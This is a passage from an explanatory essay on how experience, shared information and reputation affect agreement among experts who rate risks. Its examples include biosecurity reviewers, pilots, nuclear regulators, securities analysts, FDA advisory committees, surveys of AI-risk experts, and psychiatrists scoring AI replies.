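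Barron and colleagues describe a study by Byard that used real forecasts to estimate how much of analysts' information was private. Private information made up 20 percent of the total precision a year before companies announced their annual earnings, and 56 percent just before the announcement. If the common information stayed fixed, that change would move the analysts from the five-case row of the table to just past the point of widest spread. But companies publish a good deal during the year, so the common information also improves and the spread may not widen at all. Byard also found that analysts were less uncertain about large firms than small ones but had less consensus about them, meaning that a smaller share of their error was common to all of them.

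The model assumes that people weight their own experience correctly. If they overrate it, both the spread and the error grow. An expert with 20 cases should give them a weight of 0.5. If everyone at that stage used 0.8 instead, the spread would rise from 0.25 to 0.64 and the expected squared error from 0.50 to 0.68. Experts could plausibly overrate their experience, since people can stay confident in judgements that statistics have shown to be nearly worthless.

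The model also assumes that any information two experts share is available to all of them. This is not true of colleagues in one office, who know the same local cases when outsiders don't. The state auditors who agreed more the longer they had worked under one manager may have been building up shared information of this kind. The model also leaves out bias and copying. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that incentives can make analysts' forecasts too optimistic, and that analysts sometimes follow one another's forecasts.

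### Why more shared evidence may not be enough

More common information always lowers the spread in this model. For experts with a private precision of 1, raising the common precision from 1 to 2 cuts the spread from 0.25 to 0.11, and raising it to 4 cuts the spread to 0.04. The expected squared error also falls, from 0.50 to 0.33 and then 0.20. Eighty cases of personal experience would reduce the error to the same 0.20 but leave a spread of 0.16, four times as large. Ratings should therefore be closer in a profession that publishes its accident reports and pools its cases than in one whose members learn just as much separately. The rules and supervised practice that bring doctors' classifications together probably work partly in this way.

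Shared evidence brings experts' judgements closer together, even when the evidence is wrong, but only if they all interpret it the same way. A standard result in statistics holds that two people with different initial beliefs will eventually agree if they see the same informative evidence and update by the rules of probability, provided neither has ruled out the truth. This result assumes that both know exactly how the evidence relates to the truth. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) showed in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that even slight uncertainty about that relationship can lead to permanent disagreement.

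One of their examples can be recast as a dispute between two inspectors over whether a type of plant is dangerous. The first initially puts the probability at 1/3 and the second at 2/3. They then read the same endless series of inspection reports, each of which either finds a fault or doesn't. The first inspector is almost certain that inspections find a fault 70 percent of the time if the plants are dangerous and 30 percent of the time if they are safe. The second is almost certain that the figures are 80 and 20 percent. Both allow a very small chance that inspections reveal nothing about danger, in which case any rate of faults is equally likely.

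If the rate settles at 70 percent, the first inspector becomes practically certain that the plants are dangerous. The second expected 80 or 20 percent, and after thousands of reports the difference is too large to be luck, so the second decides that inspections are uninformative and keeps a 2/3 probability that the plants are dangerous. Their estimates are then 1/3 apart, and further reports won't bring them closer. If the rate settles at 80 percent, the second inspector becomes practically certain while the first stays at 1/3, so the gap is 2/3. If it settles at a rate neither expected, both keep their original estimates. In every case they finish at least 1/3 apart, however small their original doubts about the inspections were.

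Experts can see all the same evidence and still disagree without being stubborn, because they may differ about when to stop trusting an instrument or, as psychiatrists sometimes do, read the same case through different frameworks. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a country suspected of running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like strong evidence, but residue everywhere would suggest that the instruments were faulty or were reacting to something in the local geology.

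It is less clear how much this matters over a real career. Agreement breaks down if the probability people give to surprising rates shrinks slowly as the rates get more surprising, as in a Pareto distribution, but not if it shrinks quickly, as in a normal distribution. Acemoglu and colleagues also proved that when the doubts are small, the two people's beliefs come very close together and stay close for a long time before they part again. Most careers would probably end before then. Persistent disagreement among seniors is more likely where doubts about the evidence are large from the start and nobody ever learns the truth, as with the inspectors in the example, who never find out whether the plants were dangerous. Both conditions are common with rare harms.

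### Biosecurity reviewers and students

The US government uses the term "dual use research of concern" for life-science research whose results somebody could misuse, with little or no modification, to cause serious harm. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) compared the ratings of 18 experienced reviewers of such research with those of 49 students. The students had recently taken part in iGEM, an annual synthetic biology competition for teams made up mostly of undergraduates. The researchers chose four past iGEM projects that had raised concern and condensed each team's safety form into an anonymous packet of four to eight pages.

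Participants reviewed about two projects each on average, out of a possible four, so each project had 8 to 11 expert and 27 to 30 student reviewers. After answering questions adapted from a US government guide, they rated the project's overall risk from 1 to 5. They also said whether the team should adopt each of eight measures, ranging from extra training to stopping the project.

Greene and colleagues predicted that the experts' ratings would vary less than the students', because experts could draw on shared knowledge and experience. They tested this by randomly shuffling the labels "expert" and "student" many times and checking how often the shuffled groups differed in variance at least as much as the real ones. Across all four projects, about half of the shuffles did (p = 0.51), and no single project showed a significant difference. On two projects, the experts' ratings covered four of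 the five points on the scale.

The experts' average rating was 2.32 and the students' was 2.93. The difference was significant and came largely from one project involving psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, which the experts rated 1.80 on average and the students 3.50. Greene and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have differed on whether illegal drugs count as a dual-use problem. If so, part of the gap came from how they understood the question, not from how large they thought the risk was.

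The experts varied more than the students when asked a broader question, what percentage of current synthetic biology research has the potential to be of concern. The average answers were nearly the same, 46 percent for the experts and 48 percent for the students, but the standard deviations were about 30 and 23 points (variances of 930 and 545, p < 0.001). The experts' answers ranged from 3 to 100 percent.

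The students' most common answer was between 41 and 50 percent, while the experts' was 10 percent or less. An answer near 50 may just mean "no idea", in which case the students agreed partly because they had little to go on. That would put them near the top of the table of cases, where people with hardly any private evidence all give about the same rating. The experts had formed their own views, which could reflect the research each of them happened to have seen.

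The same experts agreed closely on a question about attitudes. Greene and colleagues asked whether synthetic biologists are generally too careless or too cautious, on a scale from 1 (way too careless) to 7 (way too cautious). Every expert answered 2, 3 or 4. The students' answers ran from 1 to 7, and 29 percent thought synthetic biologists were too cautious. The experts seem to have shared a professional outlook that favours care but disagreed about how much of the research needs it.

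The experts also often disagreed on what to do. Two randomly chosen experts who had reviewed the same project gave the same answer on about 60 percent of the eight measures. They agreed 81 percent of the time on the two drastic measures, modifying or stopping the project, but mostly because few experts wanted either. On the other six, they agreed 53 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had answered yes or no by tossing coins.

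The finding of no difference in variance is weaker than it may look. Greene and colleagues report that their samples gave an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 points in average ratings, but differences in variance are harder to detect. With ten experts and 28 students on a project, the students' variance would have to be about 3.6 times the experts' for the difference to be significant in a standard F test. The experts could have agreed moderately more or less than the students without the study detecting it.

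Geography probably made agreement easier for the experts than for the students. All 18 experts came from the United States, Canada or Europe, while the students came from every inhabited continent except Australia. If national attitudes to risk differ, that alone should have made the students' ratings more scattered, and some students may also have struggled with the English packets. The experts still did not agree detectably more than the students, which makes it less likely that experience had brought their judgements much closer together.

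The choice of projects may have made the experts look more divided than they usually are. The competition bans work with the most dangerous pathogens, and the researchers looked for projects that had worried somebody, so all four were borderline. The average ratings of three of the four did not differ significantly. With cases so alike, even good judges would have a low ICC. The reviewers also worked alone and could not ask the teams questions, and several wrote that they lacked the information they needed.

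The outcomes of these projects are unknown, so nobody can say which group was more accurate. Accuracy matters here because the model predicts equal spread for two groups at opposite ends of the curve. The students may have clustered around a vague common impression, and the experts around something much nearer the truth. But the experts may also have learned little about misuse, since reviewers seldom find out whether anybody misused a project they approved. Greene and colleagues reported variances and averages, which cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

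### What a panel can miss

In the United States, a committee that reviews dual-use research must have at least five members. Greene and colleagues calculated how often such a committee would have no member who holds a view shared by a substantial minority of experts. Two of the eight experts who made recommendations on a project about insect vectors would have stopped it. If a quarter of all experts would do the same, the chance that five randomly chosen reviewers include none of them is 0.75⁵, or 23.7 percent. For the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight would have stopped, the chance is 51.3 percent.

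A committee would need 11 members to bring the chance of missing the view from 23.7 percent to below 5 percent. These figures are rough because they rest on eight people. With two out of eight holding the view, the true share of experts who hold it could be anywhere from about 3 to 65 percent, and the chance that a five-person panel misses it then ranges from 85 percent to under 1 percent. Institutions also do not pick reviewers at random, and if they recruit from one department or professional network, a minority view is more likely to be absent.

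Several of the researchers' suggestions for reducing disagreement would give experts more shared information. Review forms could include the considerations that mattered in past cases, how often projects of a given kind succeed, or roughly how many people have the skills to misuse a technique. The form in this study contained questions and a definition but none of this information. Students rated each project before and after answering the questions, and their average ratings did not change (p = 0.83).

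Some of the disagreement comes from values, and evidence cannot remove it. Two reviewers may both put the chance of misuse at 1 in 10,000 and still differ over whether that is acceptable. Greene and colleagues propose a common threshold modelled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, which is a level of risk so low that nearly everyone would accept it. They admit that the risk of deliberate misuse is much harder to calculate than the risk of a reactor accident.

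### Pilots with thousands of hours

Helicopter incidents leave a record that researchers can check ratings against. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) compared 36 experienced military pilots with 28 trainees. All were Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school, so the groups differed mainly in age and experience. The pilots had flown an average of 2,412 hours and the trainees 55. Each man rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident, such as power loss or a bird strike, from 0 to 100.

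The experienced pilots' ratings had a larger standard deviation than the trainees' for 10 of the 13 incidents. Their average variance across all 13 was about 660, compared with 579 for the trainees. Thomson and colleagues did not test this difference. It is small, and the same men rated every incident, so the ten results are not independent. But thousands of hours of flying had evidently not brought the experienced pilots' ratings closer together.

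The pilots' ratings nevertheless matched how often each kind of incident had happened more closely, with an average correlation of 0.29, against −0.04 for the trainees. Five incidents worried the trainees significantly more than the pilots, and three of those (electrical failures, lightning strikes and bird strikes) did not appear in the accident record at all. Thomson and colleagues think the training course may explain this, because instructors discuss rare and common accidents at about the same length.

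The pilots' lower error and slightly wider spread match what the model predicts for the early part of the curve. The trainees had all just taken the same courses, so most of what they knew was common information. The pilots had that information plus experience from their own flights. They also had more common information than the trainees, because after each accident a committee sends every unit a report that divides the blame, in percentages, among causes such as pilot error and faulty maintenance. Those reports should have brought the pilots' ratings closer together, so if the model applies to the pilots, their separate experiences must have pushed the ratings apart at least as strongly.

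A simpler explanation is that the pilots interpreted "riskiness" differently. With the frequency of incidents held constant, a pilot still tended to give higher ratings to incidents he thought were more likely to injure or kill someone (the average partial correlation was 0.43). Two pilots with identical knowledge would give different ratings if one thought mainly about how often an incident happens and the other about how badly it ends. This ambiguity also makes the 0.29 an imperfect measure of accuracy, since the ratings of a pilot who took severity into account would match the frequencies less well.

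### Accident investigators and nuclear regulators

Airlines try to remove ambiguity from risk ratings with risk matrices, which define risk as likelihood multiplied by severity. Karanikas and Kaspers (2016), in *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, tested how well this works at a large European airline. Ten accident investigators assessed the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the risk level of 12 real events. Their agreement was low to moderate, even though assessing such events is close to their daily work.

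In a related exercise, the two researchers used software to weight the judgements of 14 experienced pilots and concluded that only four could reliably serve as experts. In *Do experts agree when assessing risks?* they urge organisations to distinguish experience from expertise and to train staff in published methods of expert judgement. The study shows that specialists can disagree about familiar events, but its abstract mentions no comparison by years of service, so it doesn't show whether the longest-serving specialists disagree more or less.

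Agreement among US nuclear regulators depended on which decision they were making. *An Evaluation of Decision Variability in Two Nuclear Power Regulatory Processes* (2026) reports a study in which senior officials of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission judged written scenarios about events at invented power plants. Ten officials, with an average of 14 years' experience of such decisions, chose how intensive an inspection should follow each of five events. Thirteen officials, including those ten, then rated the safety significance of the problems in five other scenarios as green, white, yellow or red, with red the most serious.

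| Scenario | Choice of inspection | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, clear signs | All chose the same | 58% green, 42% white |
| Low risk, less clear | All chose the same | 50% green, 50% white |
| Medium risk | 56% baseline, 44% special | 59% green, 33% white, 8% yellow |

The officials agreed completely about inspections after low-risk events. For the two high-risk events, 78 and 89 percent of them chose the same type of inspection, though when the signs of danger were less clear, most chose a milder one. Two randomly chosen officials would have disagreed slightly more than half the time about the safety significance of even the low-risk events. A subject expert judged 96 percent of the inspection choices to be in proportion to the risk, but only 64 percent of the significance ratings, with 21 percent too severe and 16 percent too lenient.

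Shared information alone does not explain the difference, since the packets for both decisions gave a calculated probability or frequency of reactor core damage, and the agency has written procedures for both. The significance colours cover narrower bands of risk, so a small difference in how an official reads the uncertainties can change the colour. Respondents also said they would normally ask the plant's operator for more information when rating significance. The agency's staff discuss such cases at length before a four-member panel votes, so individual survey answers probably overstate how much the final decisions vary.

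One official explained that a high-risk scenario resembled a past event that had ended in a red rating, and so recommended the more intensive inspection, which the subject expert also thought right. Colleagues who had never dealt with that event could not have reasoned this way. Officials also differed for reasons unrelated to evidence. Some preferred to begin with a lighter inspection and escalate if inspectors found something, while others began with a heavier one to be safe. The agency could settle this second kind of disagreement by adding a sentence to its procedures, but it could share one official's knowledge of an old event only by publishing the case.

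All the respondents were experienced, so the study has no junior group. The researchers also did not analyse whether officials with more years of experience agreed more with one another. They noticed that confidence seemed to fall as years of experience rose, but did not test this because there were so few respondents.

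## Reputation and hierarchy: when stated judgements differ from private ones

The reviewers, pilots and officials in these studies gave their ratings to researchers, and their careers did not depend on the answers. At work, a rating usually has the expert's name on it and colleagues see it. If things go badly, someone may ask why one expert disagreed with the others. Experts therefore have reasons to state something other than what they believe, and close agreement among them may reflect caution about dissenting.

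Suppose each expert forms a private view and then reports it after moving it a fraction k of the way towards the consensus:

stated rating = own view + k × (consensus − own view)

If each expert shifts their stated rating a fraction k of the way from their private judgement towards the consensus, their distance from the consensus shrinks to (1 − k) of what it was. Variance depends on squared distances, so it shrinks to (1 − k)² of its original value. With k = 0.4, a variance of 0.25 in private judgements becomes 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09 in stated ratings.

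In the model of private experience, the spread was 0.25 among experts who had each handled 20 cases. Anyone who took the 0.09 at face value would infer that each expert had handled either about 2 cases or about 180. The ICC would also be misleading. If the common information were only a base rate, the ICC would rise from 0.50 to 0.74 even though nobody had learned anything.

When juniors move their stated ratings towards a senior's, the group's average moves towards the senior's rating too. The average would stay the same if everyone instead moved the same fraction of the way towards the group's average. Suppose a senior privately rates a project 4 and three juniors rate it 3, 2 and 2, an average of 2.75. If the senior speaks first and the juniors each move 0.4 of the way to 4, they say 3.4, 2.8 and 2.8. The variance falls from 0.92 to 0.33 and the average rises half a point to 3.25, although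 the senior has offered no evidence.

A negative k describes people who exaggerate their differences from the group to attract attention. At k = −0.4, a true spread of 0.25 appears as 0.49.

### Securities analysts

Forecasters are useful for studying these incentives because many of them publish forecasts of the same quantity, which can later be compared with the true figure. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, studied securities analysts, who forecast companies' earnings for brokerage firms. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts (those far from the consensus), even with accuracy held constant.

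As expected given those penalties, inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised more often. Publishing later lets an analyst see what others have said before committing to a number. Junior analysts therefore appear to agree more than senior analysts do, at least in public.

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, counted a forecast as bold if it departed from both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had more experience, had a better record or worked for a larger brokerage, and less likely if they followed many industries. Bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones, so experienced analysts differ partly because they use information that cautious forecasts leave out. Selection may explain part of the link between experience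 and boldness, since brokerages had already dismissed some juniors whose bold forecasts were wrong.

These results compare seniority levels and do not show that analysts as a whole hide their disagreements. In *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, Chen and Jiang found that analysts on average overweight their private information when they forecast earnings, which corresponds to a negative k. Juniors could still be less prone to this than seniors.

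Recommendations to buy or sell a share seem to work differently. Jegadeesh and Kim (2007), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that share prices react more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves closer. That makes sense if analysts usually shade their recommendations towards the consensus, because an analyst who departs from it anyway probably has a strong reason.

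Career incentives can also push everyone's forecasts in the same direction. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to make a good career move. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for the careers of analysts covering shares that their own firm had underwritten. If all analysts shared this optimism, their forecasts would be biased, but measures of agreement would not detect it.

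### Economists who forecast the whole economy

Among economists who forecast growth, inflation or interest rates, the effect of experience is less clear. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, assumed that a forecaster's reward depends on how far the forecast is from the outcome and from the average of everyone else's forecasts. Distance from the outcome always lowers the reward, but distance from the average may lower it, in which case forecasters herd, or raise it, in which case they scatter. Lamont thought forecasters could become either more or less inclined to herd as they age.

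*The Numbers Game* (The University of Chicago Magazine, 1996) describes an analysis of Business Week's year-end forecasts from 1971 to 1992, by 118 economists and 15 computer models. Economists' growth forecasts moved a further 0.22 percentage points from the consensus for every ten years of experience, a noticeable change when growth is often only 2 or 3 percent. Forecasts also became less accurate as the economists grew older and more established.

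Seniority itself was probably not the cause. Economists who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers, while scattering rose sharply among 11 who founded consulting firms under their own names. Owners gain more from publicity than employees do, and Lamont thought a successful forecast helps a reputation more than a failed one hurts it. If so, an owner can benefit from predicting a recession that nobody else expects.

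Later work on other surveys did not find the same drift. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, studied the Wall Street Journal's twice-yearly panel from 1982 to 2002. Economists with ten years on the panel were about 0.04 percentage points closer to the average interest-rate forecast than newcomers, a very small effect in the opposite direction to Lamont's. The result was similar after allowing for lasting differences between individuals, so the departure of extreme forecasters probably does not explain it. Mitchell and Pearce did confirm the effect of ownership. Economists whose firms bore their names were 0.13 to 0.22 points further from the average than others, several times the effect of ten years on the panel.

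Anonymity may explain some of the conflict. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, contradicted Lamont's results using a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and attributed the conflict to a difference in method between the two surveys. The Philadelphia survey publishes forecasts without names, which would remove much of the reward for standing out. The Livingston survey also withholds names, and Mitchell and Pearce report that a study of its unemployment forecasts found no tendency to become more radical with age. However, the Wall Street Journal prints names, and its forecasters didn't become more radical either, so publishing names is not enough to produce the effect.

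Boldness was associated with accuracy among securities analysts but with error among Lamont's economists. One likely reason is that an analyst can learn things about a company that others don't know, whereas economists forecasting interest rates mostly read the same public statistics. Of the 33 economists who made at least 20 forecasts for the Wall Street Journal, none predicted the long-term bond rate or the yen better than someone who assumed no change. Their departures from the consensus reflected little private knowledge, so a wide spread among senior economists can't be interpreted in the same way as one among senior analysts.

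### The opposite theory: bold juniors and conservative seniors

*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who makes a series of investment decisions on one project and wants to look like a fast learner. Early on, the manager reacts strongly to new information, because a big reaction suggests that the information is good. Later, a large change of course would suggest that the earlier decisions were poor, so the manager becomes too conservative and stops responding to new evidence. Theories of herding usually predict almost the reverse, with juniors staying close to the group because being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong in company.

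Suppose new inspection results convince a newly hired engineer and a veteran that the risk at a plant has risen from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale. The new engineer rates it 4 to seem perceptive. The veteran, who has rated it 2 every year for eight years, rates it 2 again. Their ratings differ by two points although both believe the risk is 3.

"Conservative" here means staying close to one's own earlier judgements, which may be far from what colleagues now think. Such old-timers could agree closely if they all started from the same rating, or disagree for years if they did not.

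The theory fits work in which one person rates the same thing repeatedly and few peers do the same, such as a plant manager's yearly update of a hazard register. Herding is more likely where many people rate the same thing at once and an employer can easily compare them, as with securities analysts. Lamont's pattern fits people who sell their opinions under their own names. Members of a committee rating a new project are most like the analysts, although a member who has publicly called that type of hazard harmless also has a record to protect.

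The analyst data fit herding better. Inexperienced analysts stayed near the consensus, whereas Prendergast and Stole predict that they would exaggerate. Their frequent revisions fit both theories, since these analysts may have been showing how quickly they learned or following the consensus as it moved.

### Voting in turn

People on a panel can defer to one another within minutes, as the Thiokol manager did over launching Challenger. A single case cannot show how often this happens, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has kept transcripts of thousands of votes by the committees of outside experts it asks whether to approve new drugs and devices. Until 2007, members generally voted aloud, one after another, in seat order. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member called on admitted to having hoped not to go first. Since 2007, members have voted simultaneously by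 pressing buttons.

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Committees were unanimous on 48 percent of questions when members voted in turn and 29 percent when they voted at the same time. They then fitted a model in which some members vote only on their own reading of the evidence while others also consider the votes before theirs. They estimated that about half of members considered earlier votes, and that on average 9 percent of the votes cast in turn would have been different if members had relied only on their own reading.

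Following earlier votes can be reasonable for each member and still harm the panel. In the model, a member's own reading of the evidence points the wrong way about 20 percent of the time. Suppose a panel has 11 such members, who start with no leaning and all consider earlier votes. The first two vote yes. The third privately leans towards no, but two readings for yes and one for no still favour yes by 4 to 1. The third therefore votes yes, and so does everyone after that, so the 11 yes votes reflect only two members' readings. Panels like this would reach the wrong majority about 6 times in 100, compared with about once in 100 if everyone voted at the same time. Real committees are harmed less because many members ignore earlier votes. Newham and Midjord's simulations suggest that voting in turn does most damage when members' information is imprecise, as it usually is for rare harms.

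Committee members with less standing followed others more. Newham and Midjord estimate that 55 percent of temporary members consider earlier votes, against 38 percent of regular members. First-time members were also more likely to side with the current majority. In *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022) similarly found that experienced panelists were more likely to vote against the majority. Neither study shows that people defer to professional rank, because both measure experience on the committee, and a temporary member may be a more eminent doctor than a regular one.

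Speaking order also matters. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory* covers meetings of a heart-device panel between 1997 and 2005 that ended with at least one dissenter. Members who spoke later were significantly more likely to be in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. This does not rule out later voters following earlier ones, because the study excluded unanimous votes, where following would have been most complete. Early speakers may also win colleagues over before those who disagree get their turn, in which case a chair who lets the most senior member open the discussion gives that person extra influence.

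### Status when nobody is watching

High-status experts may have more influence even when nobody knows who they are. For *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to review 47 research proposals. Each reviewer first scored proposals alone. The researchers then showed 247 of the reviewers artificial scores, presented as coming from other, anonymous reviewers. They chose at random whether these scores were higher or lower than the reviewer's own, except at the ends of the scale. A control group saw no other scores.

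Reviewers changed their scores 47 percent of the time. Very highly cited reviewers changed theirs 24 percent less often than others, and women 13 percent more often than men. If other reviewers changed half of their scores, the highly cited would change about 38 percent. After revision, the panel's average would therefore move closer to the highly cited reviewers' initial scores, even without anyone deferring to them.

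Highly cited reviewers may have been right to hold firm if they knew more. The experiment can't show whether they were, because the other scores were invented and the proposals had no known correct score. But peer regard was only a weak guide to accuracy in Burgman and colleagues' workshops, which is a reason not to assume that they knew more.

Reviewers also raised very low scores 24 percent of the time but lowered very high ones 64 percent of the time. If safety reviewers behave similarly, an alarming rating would be less likely to change during discussion than a reassuring one. Randomised evidence on such questions is limited, as Boudreau (2026) says of scientific peer review in general in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*.

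### What private first ratings and anonymity change

If everyone privately writes down a rating before the discussion, no one can copy the first speaker, and the organisation has a record of how much people disagreed. Anonymity deals with a different problem by removing the penalty for giving a rating that differs from everyone else's.

The FDA's reform made votes independent but not anonymous, since members still state their votes for the record once voting has closed. Unanimity still fell sharply, so much of the earlier agreement did not depend on fear of being named as a dissenter. Newham and Midjord attribute that agreement to members following earlier votes. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 FDA meetings from 1999 to 2016, instead links most of the fall in unanimity, from about 45 to 26 percent of questions, to broader discussion before the vote. Once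 the researchers controlled for how varied the discussion was, the direct effect of the voting method more than halved and was no longer significant.

Their explanation is that members who can't hear others' votes before casting their own have to find out what colleagues know before the vote. After the change, members put more of their questions to each other and shared the speaking time more equally. Drugs that committees recommended were also less likely to be withdrawn later or to receive the agency's strongest safety warning, even though committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs. This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed in drug regulation around 2007 could have contributed. Still, it is unusual in linking a fall in expert agreement to better outcomes.

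The evidence for anonymity is weaker and comes mostly from comparing named and unnamed economic surveys. Teplitskiy and colleagues' reviewers were anonymous throughout and still changed nearly half of their scores, so an anonymous second round, as in a Delphi study, can bring ratings together without anyone offering a new argument. Names may also make people more careful. Mitchell and Pearce chose the Wall Street Journal panel partly because publishing names presumably gives forecasters a reason to think hard.

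To separate strategic agreement from real agreement, a researcher would have the same people rate the same cases once privately and once by name. Half should give the named rating first, because people remember what they said. Some should rate privately both times, so that the researcher can separate occasion noise from the effect of an audience. The two spreads then give an estimate of k:

k = 1 − √(named spread / private spread)

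The estimate of k should be separate for each professional level, because a difference in k can reverse a comparison between levels. Suppose juniors have a private spread of 0.25 and a k of 0.4, while seniors have a private spread of 0.16 and report exactly what they think. The named ratings would show a spread of 0.09 for juniors and 0.16 for seniors. Anyone who saw only the named ratings would conclude that experience had increased disagreement among the seniors, although they agree more than the juniors do in private.

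## Expert ratings of AI risk

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. They are among the most senior people in AI by peer recognition, but they disagree about how dangerous it is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites Hinton and Bengio as arguing that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, and LeCun as putting the chance of this at practically zero.

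AI experts get little feedback on whether their risk ratings are too high or too low, because the AI catastrophes that worry people most have not happened. Analysts who forecast company earnings, by contrast, soon learn the true figure. Researchers can still measure how much AI experts disagree, and whether the disagreement is related to their subject, their familiarity with particular arguments or their seniority. Several surveys have compared experts by subject or role, and Field compared them by familiarity, but researchers have hardly tested seniority.

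### Specialists rating their own risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent exercise, a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as a post at an AI research lab or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database and through other participants' referrals, and 163 of them took part. The other participants came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form.

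The experts took part in three anonymous rounds between September and November 2025. In the second and third rounds they saw the distribution of earlier answers, with reasons but no names, and could revise their own. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Apart from one question about their top concerns, experts rated only the risks they had relevant knowledge of, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

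For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. Assuming no new precautions, experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The highest average was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

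Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, although their typical estimates of overall harm were near the middle of the scale. For dangerous capabilities, the published confidence interval for the average probability ran from 16.9 to 26.4 percent, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 27 points if all 120 experts in that area answered. With a spread that wide, and since probabilities cannot be below zero, many experts must have given figures near zero and a minority must have given figures far above the average.

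Some of this disagreement probably comes from the rating scale. An expert who thinks first of financial losses may find $100 billion easy to imagine, while one who thinks first of deaths may find a million hard to imagine. Experts also disagreed more about risks without a historical record, such as AI systems acting against human goals, than about risks such as cybercrime, where past losses give them a common starting point.

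The experts agreed more on who is exposed to each risk. They rated the vulnerability of seven groups, such as AI users and developers, from 1 to 5. Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90 percent of ratings falling within one point of the median and more than 60 percent matching it exactly. Experts reached consensus on 81 percent of the group-risk combinations with a median rating of 5, but on only 14 percent of those with a median of 3.

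Part of that gap comes from the scale itself. A median of 5 means that at least half the experts chose 5, which is already close to the 60 percent that the rule requires. A median of 3 can occur with far fewer experts choosing 3. If 30 percent choose 2, 30 percent choose 3, 30 percent choose 4 and the rest split evenly between 1 and 5, the median is 3 but only 30 percent chose it. The first half of the rule has the opposite effect, because it allows ratings a point above or below a median of 3. Still, the figures probably exaggerate how much more experts agree about extreme cases.

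Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may also be more worried than AI experts in general, because worried people are more likely to nominate themselves and because specialists rated the risks they had chosen to work on. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts chose their top three concerns from the whole list, but twentieth in the severity ratings, which only specialists gave.

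### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* gives more insight than the Delphi study into why specialists in the same subject disagree, because its researchers interviewed the raters. Three certified psychiatrists each scored 360 replies from four AI models to invented messages about mental-health problems. They used five-point scales for eight qualities, including correctness, empathy, and the severity and likelihood of harm. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and discussing practice ratings.

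The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening. Severity and likelihood of harm, the two qualities closest to a risk rating, had ICCs of 0.186 and 0.161. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range to 0.223–0.556, which is still poor to fair.

The psychiatrists disagreed most on some of the most dangerous topics. The researchers measured disagreement as the average distance of the three scores from their mean. It was 0.602 points for replies that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for those that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention-deficit disorder. The researchers highlight suicide and self-harm. These gaps are modest. Scores of 5, 4 and 4 have an average distance of 0.44, and scores of 5, 4 and 3 have one of 0.67, so even on suicide the psychiatrists were usually within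 a point or two of each other.

The low ICCs are therefore partly due to the replies being similar. One psychiatrist's harm scores averaged 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, so close to the top of the scale that they could hardly differ between replies. On the printed scales, 5 means no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists used the scales as printed, this psychiatrist, who was the strictest on most qualities, saw the least danger, but the researchers interpret the high scores as a sign that this psychiatrist saw the most.

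In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different way of judging replies. The first mainly asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed those that could not. The second asked whether a reply would encourage the person to seek help, so a safe but cold reply failed. The third emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which an AI cannot see, and wanted the AI to state explicitly that it was not a professional.

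These views affected the ratings on the boundaries item. The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that the first psychiatrist rated 4. The first was satisfied if a reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The researchers conclude that more calibration could not resolve the disagreement, because someone would have to give up a defensible clinical view.

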